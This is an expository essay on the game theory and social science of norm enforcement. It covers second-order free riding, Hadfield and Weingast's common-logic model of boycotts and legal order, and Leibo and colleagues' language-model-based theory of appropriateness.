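The idea is harder to extend from the prisoner's dilemma to ordinary trade. A buyer who gets shoddy goods on the first day has good reason to think the next seller is honest, so boycotting that seller would only hurt the buyer. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, solve this with an initial trust-building phase in which people do not react to cheating. By the time buyers are supposed to stop buying, they can reasonably believe that cheating began long ago and has already spread.

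All of these constructions assume that everyone can respond to incentives. Wolitzky describes his work with Takuo Sugaya, which gives each player a small fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. In a large enough anonymous community, average payoffs then fall almost to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the other players are. This happens because when, say, a thousand people always cheat, one more person cheating hardly changes what happens next, so the threat of collapse deters nobody. Letting people recognise one another does not help much if any given pair rarely meets. Gossip does help, because a partner who passes on what she has heard about everybody else conveys far more than anyone could learn from their own encounters.

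Kandori's second result uses this kind of information. If everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, it can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Deb and González-Díaz explain that the labels distinguish people who have cheated or seen cheating from those who have not, so partners can punish only the cheat.

But somebody has to supply the information, and honest reporting is another service that people may leave to others. Wolitzky gives the example of eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. A study of transactions in 2006 and 2007 found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly, and in 2008 the company changed its system so that only sellers received ratings. Severe punishment can also discourage honest reporting. In models by Nageeb Ali and David Miller,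 people will tell the truth about an offender if ostracism is temporary but not if it is permanent. Labels also work less well when a cheat can come back under a new name, because established members may then have to treat every newcomer badly for a while, including the honest ones.

### What the punisher gets out of it

Reputation is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions about human nature. In *Norms, Rationality, and Communication*, Engert tries to explain norms through reputation without relying on habit, conscience, altruism or a desire for esteem. A punisher can also gain more directly. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) distinguishes punishment that only reduces a free rider's advantage from punishment that gets him to start contributing. The second kind can leave the punisher better off over several rounds, as in the public goods game, but this does not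 explain why anyone would punish a stranger who is just passing through town.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams proposed in 1997 that norms can arise because people want esteem. Thinking less of someone takes no effort and carries no risk, so people have no reason to leave it to others. Norms can arise this way if most people agree about what deserves esteem, others might notice a breach, and everyone knows both of these things. McAdams probably has the best explanation of mild disapproval. But somebody still has to voice the disapproval. The desire for esteem can make up for the risk of confronting a queue-jumper only if others in the queue admire people who speak up.

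In *Law and Social Norms* (2000), Eric Posner treats conformity as a signal. People who value the future make better partners because they will not give up a long relationship for a quick gain, but nobody can directly see how much another person values the future. Someone who follows a burdensome custom, or refuses to deal with those who ignore it, shows that he can wait for the rewards of being trusted. Punishing is then worthwhile because it requires a sacrifice. The theory explains why people enforce apparently pointless customs, since almost any burdensome act can serve as a signal if people read it that way. For the same reason, it does little to predict which acts they will choose. Engert's theory does not rely on such hidden differences between people.

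In Henrich and Boyd's model, punishment can persist even if punishers gain nothing from it. They assume that people mostly imitate the successful but also have a weak tendency to copy whatever is common. When nearly everyone obeys a rule and punishes offenders, offences are rare, failures to punish them are rarer, and failures to punish those failures are rarer still. The disadvantage of being a punisher shrinks at each level, until even a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Once punishment is stable at that level, it makes punishing worthwhile at every level below. The model explains why punishment lasts better than it explains how punishment begins, because copying the majority works against the first few punishers.

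This account is about how people learn to punish and does not imply that they punish nonconformity as such. The title of *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) summarizes its finding, which suggests that human punishers care about what an offender did and not just how unusual it was. Some of the behaviors covered by "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title would then be less likely in practice, even though their mathematics allows them.

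Group selection explains punishment by the advantage it gives the group. *Model 11*, an online tutorial, recreates a 2003 simulation by Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson in which punishing puts people at a disadvantage within their group, but groups with more cooperation do better against others. Members of a losing group need not die, since they can disband and join the winners. Group selection sustains punishers more easily than people who simply cooperate, because cooperators make a sacrifice in every round, while punishers do so only when somebody offends. Of these explanations, this one most clearly favours norms that are good for the group, though a norm that helps a group defeat its neighbours may make life miserable for its own members.

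These motives can work together, and *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) points out that many models solve both free-rider problems only where some other mechanism already favours cooperation. But the explanations predict different behaviour. If people punish for reputation, esteem or signalling, they should do it less when nobody is watching. Someone who learned to punish by copying others might punish even when unobserved, but should stop after moving to a place where nobody punishes.

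### Getting to an equilibrium

Boyd and Richerson's argument and Kandori's theorems prove that an equilibrium, a pattern of conduct that nobody can gain by abandoning alone, exists under certain conditions. Kandori's result about labels is a folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, so it does little to predict which one they will reach.

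In the village that needs a ditch, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to dig. The first family to dig and fine the others would spend 4 sacks on the work and 4 on imposing the fines. Each of the others would lose 2 sacks to the fines, less than the 4 it would spend on digging, so they still wouldn't dig. If four families began together, the fifth would do best to join them, and none of the four would want to stop. But the four would first have to agree on what counted as a family's share of the digging, and each would have to expect the other three to fine anyone who fell short.

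## How a shared classification of wrongs coordinates punishment

Suppose the village starts digging its ditch, and one family sends a twelve-year-old to dig in place of a father with a bad back. Some neighbours call this shirking and others think it is fair. A fine from only one neighbour will be too small to deter anybody. The family may also not have known that anyone would object. Axelrod's simulation and most other models of punishment avoid this difficulty because everyone in them agrees on what counts as cheating.

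In *What is Law?* (2011; final version 2012), the legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast start from disagreement about what counts as a wrong. They ask how people who disagree in this way could deter wrongs without a state.

### One seller and two buyers

The model has one seller and two buyers, Anna and Ben. In each period, each buyer pays a price P in advance for goods worth V, which cost the seller c to supply. Sometimes the seller can save c by taking a shortcut that one of the buyers would regard as a breach of contract, leaving that buyer with worthless goods. For each buyer, such an opportunity arises with probability θ in each period.

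Anna and Ben judge deliveries by private standards. Anna might run a factory that keeps no stock, so a delivery three days late stops her machines, while Ben has a full warehouse and would hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast use a similar example to show that such differences can have practical reasons. People who find new ways of doing business need new things from their suppliers, and outsiders cannot easily work out what those things are.

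No court or police force can punish the seller, and the buyers cannot make a pact with each other. Each buyer can only refuse to buy for one period. They also have no sympathy for each other, so Ben's losses do not bother Anna.

If the seller cheats one buyer, he saves c now. If both buyers then stay away for a period, he loses the profit on two sales, which is P − c each. He multiplies this loss by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, because it comes later. A joint boycott deters him if

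2δ(P − c) > c,

while a lone boycott fails if δ(P − c) < c. The model assumes that both conditions hold, so the buyers can deter him only together.

With a price of 7, a cost of 3 and a discount factor of 0.5, the seller earns 4 on each honest sale and saves 3 by cheating. If Anna alone stays away, he loses 4 in the next period, which is worth 2 to him now, so he cheats. If Ben stays away too, he loses 8, worth 4 now, and cheating no longer pays.

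Suppose the goods are worth 10 to a buyer and the chance of a wrong is 0.2. An honest sale leaves Anna 3 better off and a dishonest one leaves her 7 worse off, so her average gain per sale is (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 7) = 1. She would therefore keep buying even from a seller who cheated her at every opportunity. If she joined a boycott, she would give up this gain without recovering the money she had already lost.

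Announcing whenever they felt wronged would not help the buyers much, because a seller cannot avoid offending them if he cannot predict what they will object to, no matter how much he fears a boycott.

### The common logic

The solution in the model is an institution that only classifies acts as wrongful or not and has no power to punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast call it a common logic. Their examples include the English common law, village customs as elders explain them, rabbinical teachings and the Archbishop of Hamburg. The institution publishes rules or past decisions so everyone can predict how it would classify a new case. When a buyer complains about a delivery, it announces whether the seller did wrong. If he did, both buyers should refuse to buy from him in the next period, whichever of them he wronged.

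The common logic is unlikely to match anyone's private standards exactly. Let r be the share of the wrongs, as a buyer sees them, that the common logic also condemns. If half of the wrongs Anna expects are late deliveries and half are bad packaging, and the common logic condemns only lateness, her r is 0.5. A seller who fears a joint boycott will deliver to her on time but keep saving money on packaging.

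Deterrence on these terms lowers Anna's risk in each period from θ to (1 − r)θ, which is worth rθV to her on average. To secure it, she has to give up one period's trade, worth V(1 − θ) − P. The benefit starts one period later and then continues indefinitely, so its present value is δ/(1 − δ) times rθV. If she expects Ben to join her, boycotting is worthwhile when

δrθV/(1 − δ) ≥ V(1 − θ) − P,

which rearranges to

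r ≥ (1 − δ)(V(1 − θ) − P)/(δVθ).

In the example, she gives up 1 now to gain 2r in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.5, all those later periods together count as much as one period now, so 2r must be at least 1, which means r must be at least one half. She will therefore join a boycott only if at least half of what she privately considers wrong is also wrong under the common logic.

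This minimum depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Smallest r at which a buyer joins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Buyers and seller are more patient (δ = 0.7) | 0.21 |
| The price is 7.5 instead of 7 | 0.25 |
| The chance of a wrong is 0.15 instead of 0.2 | 1 |
| The chance of a wrong is 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 2, so nobody joins |

A higher price makes boycotting easier because it leaves the buyer less profit to give up. In the last two rows, the seller has fewer chances to cheat, so trade is worth more to Anna and deterrence is worth less. At a risk of 10%, she would not boycott even if the common logic matched her standards perfectly. Boycotts may therefore get the least support in markets that are already fairly honest.

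These conditions also distinguish the model from a coordination problem such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, because Anna would rather have no common logic than make sacrifices for one that ignores most of her complaints.

### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

If everyone follows these strategies, the seller never does anything that the common logic classifies as wrong, and there are no boycotts. But if he wrongs Ben by mistake, Anna has lost nothing, so it is not obvious why she should skip a purchase.

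She does so because of what Ben and the seller would conclude if she didn't. They cannot observe her r, which may have fallen since the last boycott, perhaps because her business has changed. They assume that she will boycott if and only if the common logic still serves her. If she goes on buying, they infer that she has given up on it. Ben will then stop boycotting too, since he can't deter the seller alone, and the seller can go back to cheating both of them.

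Suppose Anna's r is 0.8. If she joins the boycott, she gets nothing in this period and an average of 2.6 in each later period, for a total present value of 2.6. If she abstains, she gets an average of 1 in this period and every later one, for a total present value of 2. Joining is worth more to her, so she gives up a purchase on Ben's behalf even if she doesn't care about him.

This answer to second-order free riding differs from Boyd and Richerson's because Anna loses the protection of the boycotts when she abstains, but nobody punishes her for it. Hadfield and Weingast rule out punishing abstainers partly because it is hard to find a reason to do it other than that everyone else does. Their solution depends on the same privacy that caused the problem. If Ben could see that Anna's r was still high, he would have no reason to read a missed boycott as a withdrawal.

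Doubt makes all of this harder. Let ε be the chance, in everyone's eyes, that the common logic has stopped serving a given buyer. Anna may then boycott for nothing because Ben has dropped out, and the minimum r rises to its old value divided by 1 − ε. With a doubt of 20%, it goes from 0.5 to 0.625. The seller also expects fewer boycotters, so deterring him now requires

2δ(1 − ε)(P − c) > c.

At 20% doubt, the left side is 3.2, just above the 3 he saves by cheating. At 25%, it is exactly 3 and no longer deters him. A buyer with an r of 0.8 would tolerate doubts of up to 37.5% if boycotts still worked. So the order can fail even when both buyers privately support it, because the seller is not sure enough that they do.

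### From boycotts to law

Hadfield and Weingast regard this arrangement as a simple legal order. Unlike a custom that arose on its own, it has someone who decides what counts as wrongful and can change that decision, as Hart's secondary rules (rules for making and changing other rules) also allow. Such an order does not require a state to enforce it, and they cite medieval Iceland and medieval merchants as examples.

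*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) derives several features of law from what a buyer such as Anna would need to know before giving up a purchase. She must be able to find out how the common logic classifies the seller's conduct, and she must be confident that Ben and the seller will reach the same answer and expect her to reach it too. The rules therefore have to be public and reasonably clear. There must also be a final authority to settle conflicts between rules, which may be why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court. If Anna followed one court and Ben another, they would sometimes boycott at different times, and neither could tell whether the other had lost confidence in the arrangement or had only interpreted the rules differently.

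In the model, rules need to be stable for the buyers' sake, because buyers give up a purchase now for protection that may take many periods to make up for the loss. Legal philosophers more commonly say that rules should be stable so that people can obey them. But to obey, the seller only needs to know the current rules before he acts, so they could change every period.

The classification has to be general because nobody can list every possible wrong in advance. Anna can apply a rule that deliveries more than four days after the agreed date are late to her next contract, but she can learn little about that contract from a ruling that one particular crate arrived too late. Even good general rules will miss some cases, especially for a buyer who does business in a new way. Such a buyer will have more confidence in an institution that lets her present evidence and argue that an existing principle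 covers her complaint.

The reasoning must also be impersonal, so that the answer does not depend on who works it out. Judges who take bribes or favour their friends make the classification harder to predict. This requirement also rules out Anna's own standards as the common logic, because Ben could neither reproduce her reasoning nor trust her to apply it against her own interests.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed similar features of law in 1964, and philosophers often defend such features as matters of fairness or respect for persons. Self-interested buyers might want them too, but the mathematics supports only part of the list. The theorem assumes that the common logic is public and unambiguous, and shows that such a logic is sufficient to coordinate boycotts, but not that it is necessary. With only two buyers and a seller, an oracle who answered every question without giving reasons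 would work just as well. Hadfield and Weingast argue for impersonal reasoning on the practical grounds that questions take time, may reveal private information, and would overwhelm any single oracle in a large market.

They also suggest that a government strong enough to enforce its rules without public help could do without these features. In a later paper, they argue that the rule of law emerges reliably only where private people are essential to enforcing it. A Jotwell review of that paper applies the idea to modern policing. Police need witnesses to choose to come forward, unless they can get the same information from telephone and internet companies. If the need for cooperation helps keep governments within the law, such methods could weaken that constraint even where the rule of law is well established.

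### How fragile is the order?

The assumption that one missed boycott destroys the order for good is severe, because people miss things for many reasons. If each buyer had a 5% chance of missing a boycott by mistake, the order would have only about a 36% chance of surviving ten boycotts. It might look stable until one failed, since a seller who obeys the rules never triggers a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast think that buyers could wait for several failures before giving up on each other, but they have not proved this, and buyers would have to go through more boycotts to learn the same thing.

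The free-riding problem of the public goods game returns once the seller faces more buyers than are needed to deter him. Hadfield and Weingast reply that a buyer who doesn't join the punishment still loses something, because her absence makes the others less confident in the common logic. This is plausible for three buyers but not for a thousand, who would barely notice one absence. Hadfield and Weingast expect the order to survive in larger communities if only a few people can punish any particular offence, and they suggest that free riding may be one reason why states took over enforcement.

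Buyers may also complain dishonestly. The model leaves out the possibility that Anna could demand money from the seller by threatening to have an honest delivery condemned. An institution open to new claims seems particularly vulnerable to such threats.

It is also unclear how such an order would begin. In the 2011 version, Anna starts by boycotting alone and announcing which common logic she is following. She stays away for a second period in the hope that Ben will join her. If she thinks he will do so with probability p, she needs

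r ≥ (1 − δ²)(V(1 − θ) − P)/(pδ²Vθ).

With the original numbers, this comes to 1.5 even if she is certain of Ben, so she would never start an order, even one she would be willing to maintain. If the discount factor were 0.7, she would need an r of 0.52 to start a boycott she was sure Ben would join, while he would need only 0.21 to join it. If she thought he was equally likely to refuse or join, she would again do nothing. People who already live under other norms have another reason to hesitate, because they may not know whether their neighbours will follow the old rules or the new ones.

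Even if an order begins, the model does not predict which one. A common logic that condemns 90% of Anna's wrongs and 50% of Ben's would satisfy both buyers in the original example, and so would one that favoured Ben. Levinson (2017), in *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order*, makes a similar complaint about books by Schauer and McAdams. He accepts that game theory can show how obeying the law might be in people's interests, but argues that it cannot explain how real legal systems emerge or why they take such different forms. Hadfield and Weingast largely concede this about their own model by leaving the choice of a common logic to future work.

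### Whom does it protect?

Hadfield and Weingast also list universality among the features of law, because a buyer will not make sacrifices to enforce rules that leave her out. But this reasoning protects only people whose help is needed. In their example, two buyers belong to an elite and a third is a peasant. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the common logic can treat anything he does to the peasant as acceptable.

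A common logic can also direct the boycott at people who have harmed nobody. Suppose Anna and Ben both regard goods as worthless if a member of a despised minority has handled them, and hiring such workers would save the seller money. A rule against hiring them fits the model exactly. The rule works better the clearer and more public it is, because the seller knows whom to turn away and each buyer knows when to boycott. The boycott doesn't need the workers' support, because they are not customers.

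Still, fewer kinds of rules can survive in this model than in Boyd and Richerson's, where a village could go on burning its own grain. Anna and Ben will not boycott to uphold a rule that makes both of them worse off, or a silly rule that by itself makes no difference to either of them. A rule survives only if it benefits the people who enforce it, though it may be terrible for everyone else.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Blogging the ARPS* (2014), a blog post, praises the 2014 paper as an account of legal order but not of the rule of law. The post argues that the rule of law also requires that officials have no way of using force outside the legal order. England's ordinary courts could work properly while the Star Chamber, a royal court notorious for arbitrary punishments, operated beside them. A buyer there could rely on the ordinary courts to classify a late delivery correctly and still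 have good reason to fear arbitrary punishment by the king.

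## The appropriateness framework: its model of action and its definition of a norm

Leibo and colleagues model people as having already absorbed a culture and acting by continuing its familiar patterns. On their account, a woman glares at a stranger who pushes into a queue because that is what somebody like her does in that situation. Most people who glare at a queue-jumper haven't calculated whether they will gain from it, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's buyers punish a seller only when they expect to gain.

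The theory first appeared in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which runs to more than 100 pages. *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an online index of the group's work, lists it as the first in a sequence whose later papers cover narrower topics. The 2026 paper restates the account of human behaviour, leaves out the earlier proposals for AI products and changes several definitions.

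### Five facts

In this theory, appropriateness is whatever guides conduct by prescribing some actions and forbidding others for a given kind of person in a given kind of situation. Leibo and colleagues want to explain five facts about it.

What is appropriate depends on context, including the situation, the role and the culture. A man may complain about his own father, for example, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence. Norms are also arbitrary, in that their content could have been different, however much people care about them. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

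Automaticity means that people usually act appropriately without thinking about it. In an example the 2024 paper takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, two colleagues chat as they hurry across a crowded campus, and it doesn't occur to either of them to mention that the junior one is coming up for promotion. Dynamism means that a norm can last for decades and then change quickly, as norms about smoking in public did. The last fact is that sanctions sustain appropriateness.

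Leibo and colleagues define a norm as conduct that a pattern of sanctions supports, so, as they acknowledge, the theory explains this last fact by definition. The fact therefore shouldn't count as a successful prediction. The explanations of the other facts, especially automaticity, depend more on the model of how people choose.

### How the actor chooses

The theory treats a person named Alice as an actor playing the part of Alice. The actor predicts what Alice would do next and does it. The idea of life as a performance comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, but in this theory a language model makes the prediction.

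Each decision begins with an observation in words, such as "Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table in front of her". The observation enters the global workspace, which holds everything the actor is taking into account at that moment. The actor then adds more pieces of text, called assemblies, some of which come from memory. To retrieve a memory, the actor turns the contents of the workspace into a query and finds the most similar stored memory, perhaps that Alice is hungry or that she likes apples.

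Other assemblies come from summary functions, which are questions the actor asks its pattern-completion network, the language model. The answer to "How long until Alice's next meal?" might be that she has a feast in an hour, which would make her more likely to eat nothing. The last question is what Alice does next, and the answer is her action. The actor then stores the whole episode as a new memory.

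In symbols, a finished workspace is

z = (o, z₁, z₂, …, a),

which is an observation o, followed by the assemblies in order, followed by the action a. When a summary function produces an assembly, the rule is

zₖ ~ p(· | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)).

The actor phrases everything in the workspace so far as a question (φ) and draws one of the likely answers at random from the network (p). It may therefore act differently on two days when it has the same information.

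Alice probably eats the apple unless she also retrieves a memory that eating apples is forbidden. A memory affects her action only if it reaches the workspace, so if she has the prohibition in memory but fails to retrieve it, she will act as if she had never heard of it.

Suppose there is a plate on the table instead of a banana. Alice doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network learned this from its training text and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. She would probably need an explicit memory that this plate was edible before she tried to eat it.

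Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and a culture have nearly the same network, at least for everyday situations, and that they behave differently mainly because they remember different things. The assumption makes the theory much simpler, but it fits a small town better than a city where people grew up in many different cultures.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* also matches the model's network to the neocortex and its memory to the hippocampus. It cites studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas. Those studies support a similarity in how brains and language models process language, but they are weak evidence that people choose their conduct the way the models do. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Leibo claimed more modestly that this is a computational model whose predictions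 researchers can compare with data.

### Two sets of questions

A decision logic is the series of questions that an actor answers before acting. Suppose that Nadia's phone rings in a quiet carriage, a part of a train where the railway asks passengers not to make calls. She could use the logic of rationality, which has three questions:

1. What are my options in this situation?
2. What would follow if I chose each of them?
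3. Which option has the highest expected value?

She can answer at her seat, walk to the end of the carriage or let the phone ring. She compares the results of each option. Answering at her seat, for example, saves her a walk but annoys the people around her.

The logic of appropriateness, which comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, has different questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
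2. Who am I in it?
3. How does someone like me behave here?

Nadia judges that she is in a quiet carriage in the morning, that she is an ordinary commuter, and that an ordinary commuter takes the call at the end of the carriage. She does not compare the value of a conversation with the value of silence. A doctor on call would answer the second question, "What kind of person am I?", differently and might pick up at once.

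Leibo and colleagues claim only that people behave as if they had answered these questions, not that people recite them to themselves. The same network can run either logic, and people learn which one to use. A manager who has to defend a decision with a cost-benefit analysis uses the first logic because that is what managers do, so in this theory rational calculation is one more norm. The theory therefore conflicts with rational-choice accounts, which start with preferences and derive norms from them.

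### Testing for precedent

In this theory, a convention depends on the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues (2024) make this precise by asking what would happen if someone edited an actor's memories. For example, if every memory of people greeting each other with "hello" became a memory of them saying "duck duck duck", an actor who follows precedent would start greeting people that way.

The edit must replace an action with a different one, so the theory needs a test for sameness. Two utterances have similar meanings in a context if swapping one for the other hardly changes what the network predicts next. The formula is

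D(p(· | c) ‖ p(· | c with v in place of u)) < ε.

Here c is the context, u and v are the two utterances, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D must be less than some small number ε. "Hello" and "hi" would usually meet this condition, so replacing one with the other would not count as a new precedent.

Let a be the action an actor remembers, a′ a different action, and f the fraction of the relevant memories that the edit changes from a to a′. An actor is sensitive to convention if changing all of these memories makes a less probable and a′ more probable. In a given context, a′ must also become steadily more probable as f rises.

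Suppose Nadia has often seen passengers' phones ring in the quiet carriage, and every passenger answered at their seat. The percentages below are invented. In the cases they don't cover, she lets the phone ring.

| Nadia's memories of other passengers | Chance that she answers at her seat | Chance that she walks out to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All answered at their seats | 70% | 20% |
| Half walked out instead (f = 0.5) | 45% | 45% |
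| All walked out instead (f = 1) | 10% | 85% |

Nadia is following precedent here. If the carriage filled with smoke, she would leave regardless of what she remembered other passengers doing, so leaving would not be a convention. Leibo and colleagues exclude skills for the same reason, since a carpenter copies a good joint mainly because it holds.

The 2024 definition was stricter because it also required the new action to become more probable than the old one. If the edit gave Nadia memories of passengers who threw their ringing phones out of the window, she might become slightly more likely to do the same. That is enough for the 2026 definition, but she would still be far more likely to answer. Since the definition covers every possible replacement action, hardly anybody would have met the 2024 requirement.

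The 2026 paper also drops a useful measure of how entrenched a convention is. In 2024, Leibo and his co-authors set a minimum probability, r, at which an actor counts as reproducing a convention. They then asked what fraction of the actor's memories would have to change before a rival action reached the same probability. If r is 40%, replacing half of Nadia's memories is enough for walking out to reach it. A convention that persisted after 90% of the relevant memories were replaced would be much more firmly established.

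For people, the test is a thought experiment, because nobody can edit a commuter's memories like this. But a language-model agent's memory is a file of text, which a researcher could edit in an afternoon.

To extend the definition from one actor to a group, Leibo and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each member will do their part. Perfect conformity is therefore unlikely in large groups. If each of 50 passengers has a 98% chance of staying off the phone during a journey, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

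### What a rebuke changes

One morning Nadia sees a man answer his phone at his seat. A woman across the aisle says, "This is the quiet carriage," and several people look at him until he hangs up. Nobody speaks to Nadia, but she now remembers the action and the response to it. When her own phone rings the next day, the actor retrieves this memory. The chance that she answers at her seat might fall from 70% to 35%, and the chance that she walks out might rise from 20% to 60%.

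An actor is sensitive to a sanction if

p(a | memories with the sanction) < p(a | memories without it),

so that remembering somebody's disapproval of an action makes the actor less likely to do it. For approval, the inequality runs the other way. The person who learns from a sanction therefore need not be its target, as in the earlier example of the friend who hears a complaint about the prime minister.

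The 2026 paper also describes a sanction as socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more probable. The rebuke meets this requirement too, because Nadia is now more likely to walk out than to answer at her seat. But a mild frown that lowered the chance of answering from 70% to 65% would meet only the first, weaker requirement. The weaker requirement seems better, since many frowns have small effects and are still sanctions.

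Neither test is enough by itself. A passenger who mentions that the signal is better at the end of the carriage may also get Nadia to walk out, although he hasn't disapproved of anything. The tests therefore need to be combined with the ordinary definition of a sanction as something that conveys approval or disapproval. The network has learned what conveys disapproval as part of learning the culture.

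The rebuke also gives Nadia an example of what a passenger in the quiet carriage does when somebody takes a call. Her chance of rebuking a caller herself might rise from 1% to 5%, and to 30% after she has seen several such rebukes. A month later, a student in the next seat starts a call, and Nadia tells him that this is the quiet carriage.

Her rebuke is conventional if she is reproducing what she has seen. It depends on precedent if editing her memories, so that the other passengers sat in silence while people made calls, would make her less likely to speak to the student. If she would speak up anyway because noise gives her a headache, her rebuke is not conventional.

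The last requirement concerns the convention's scope. The 2024 version defined a generic convention as one that everyone in a society takes part in reproducing. The 2026 version requires only that a large group of people, mostly strangers to one another, take part, which is more realistic. If passengers all over the country rebuke callers in quiet carriages because they have seen others do it, the convention is generic.

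In the appropriateness framework, choosing one action over another in some context is normative when at least one generic convention of sanctioning encourages the first action or discourages the second. Walking out to take the call is therefore normative for Nadia.

For a behaviour to be normative, only the sanctioning of it has to be conventional. Careful carpentry can be normative, since people generally praise it and criticise shoddy work, even though carpenters take care for reasons that have little to do with precedent. Conversely, making bolts to fit the nuts that others already make is a convention even if nobody disapproves of an odd-sized bolt.

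Under this definition, the school bully who hits anyone who sits on his bench is not enforcing a norm, because he is the only one who does it and so there is no generic convention of sanctioning. The definition excludes this case without mentioning rights or judgements about right and wrong, which other sanctioning theories had difficulty doing. But suppose that pupils all over the country began scolding anyone who sat on such a bench, just because they had seen it done, and none of them thought sitting there was wrong. The framework would count this as a norm. Hart would probably say that something was missing, because the pupils do not accept the rule as a standard for their own conduct.

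The framework also explains differently why people punish others at their own expense. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a slight tendency to copy the majority kept punishment going when it brought the punisher no gain. The appropriateness framework relies on precedent alone, and Nadia can speak up without expecting to gain anything. But she may also remember a passenger who spoke up and got shouted at for the rest of the journey. If that memory reaches the workspace, it should make her more likely to stay silent, so the framework does not entirely solve the problem of second-order free riding.

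### Rules in words and rules in the weights

The "No phone calls" sign in the quiet carriage states an explicit norm, one that people can express in words that everyone in the community shares. Laws and proverbs are the main examples. The limit on how loudly two friends in the carriage may whisper is an implicit norm. Passengers would mostly agree about who had gone too far, but they could not state a rule that fitted their judgements. Leibo and colleagues give the examples of how close to stand in conversation and how much to tip in a restaurant.

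An explicit norm starts as a sentence in memory and takes effect when the actor retrieves it into the workspace. An implicit norm is stored in the network's weights, so the actor can follow it without retrieving anything. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of a card game has only explicit norms to go by, apart from habits picked up in similar games.

Explicit norms can become implicit through consolidation. If the actor retrieves the same rule often enough, further training builds it into the weights. The 2024 paper describes a test for this, which is to delete the memory and see whether the behavior changes. If a passenger on her second trip lost her memory of the sign, she might take a call at her seat. If she lost it after years of commuting, her behavior would not change, because taking a call there would no longer occur to her.

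The theory explains automaticity by the number of steps between observation and action, with more steps requiring more mental effort. Applying an unfamiliar rule takes a long chain of thought, which a distraction such as memorising a string of digits keeps interrupting by taking up the workspace. An implicit norm needs only a short chain, so people can follow it while distracted. This is why the colleagues on the busy campus can keep up a polite conversation while dodging students and climbing stairs.

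Norms of the two kinds can conflict. Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a legal limit of 65 miles an hour where everybody expects drivers to do 75. A driver may keep to 65 one day and do 75 the next because somebody honks at her. Both speeds can be normative under their definition, which requires only that at least one convention of sanctioning support an action.

Leibo and his co-authors (2026) write that implicit norms appear to take precedence when implicit and explicit norms conflict. People can often argue themselves out of an explicit norm. For example, someone who feels she ought to give money to distant strangers may decide that richer people should do it first. An implicit norm is much harder to argue with, because reasoning takes place in the workspace and does not change the weights. On this view, implicit norms change through repetition.

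The framework's main evidence for implicit norms comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's studies of "moral dumbfounding". Participants heard about someone who ate the family dog after it had died, and many condemned this. They gave reasons, dropped them when reminded of details that ruled them out, and still condemned it when they had no reasons left. An implicit norm would produce this pattern, but so would a participant's private doubt that the story was as harmless as the researchers said.

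In the 2024 paper, implicit norms prevail only when people act in private, an important qualification that the 2026 paper does not repeat. In public, people also consider which norm others are likely to enforce, and how severely. A state can therefore make drivers obey a new speed limit that feels absurdly slow, at least where there are cameras. Without this qualification, the theory would have trouble explaining why anyone obeys an unfamiliar law that goes against habit.

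### Strangers and friends

In his talk, Leibo says that his team chose to use "norm" only for conduct among strangers, and "appropriateness" for conduct among both strangers and people who know each other. For example, the regulars on the 7.40 train have known one another for years. They let Tom take calls at his seat because his wife is ill, and they tease Nadia about the day she told off the student. In the framework, this conduct falls under appropriateness but doesn't count as a norm.

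Understandings among friends or colleagues depend on what those particular people have done. Friends may take turns paying for dinner, so whether Alice should pay tonight depends on who paid last time. An employee and a manager may agree that leaving early on Fridays is fine, whatever the contract says. One person can also change such an understanding alone, since a single betrayal may end a friendship and make everything that went with it inappropriate, whereas no one person can abolish the norm of keeping quiet in a train's quiet carriage.

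The distinction is sensible, but it has an odd result for small communities. In a village of five families who all know each other, a rule that each family must help dig the ditch would be a narrow convention backed by sanctions, not a norm. Much of the research on enforcement concerns communities not much bigger than this. Leibo and colleagues do not say how many strangers a convention must involve to count as a norm.

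### How norms last and how they change

Leibo and colleagues offer two conjectures about groups of such actors. The first, norm stability, is that a population with an established norm will tend to keep it, because every sanction makes people who learn of it more likely to comply and adds to the precedents for sanctioning. The second, norm adoption, is that new actors who join the population will take up its norms. A newcomer sees others sanction, avoids the conduct they disapprove of, and in time starts sanctioning too. Leibo and colleagues have not proved either conjecture, though later experiments with language-model agents bear on the second.

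The second conjecture depends on two assumptions, which the 2024 paper states more clearly. The newcomer must recognise sanctions as sanctions and have a network similar to everyone else's. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, did not at first recognise their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions until she understood.

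A norm may also weaken once nearly everyone follows it, as happened in the longer runs of Axelrod's simulation. If everyone in the quiet carriage obeys the rule, nobody is rebuked, and a new commuter sees only people walking out to take calls. She can learn to do the same, but she has no precedent for what to do when somebody takes a call in their seat. Gossip could supply that precedent, because passengers can complain about people who take calls even when nobody is taking one. The first conjecture is therefore more plausible for norms that people talk about or that somebody occasionally breaks.

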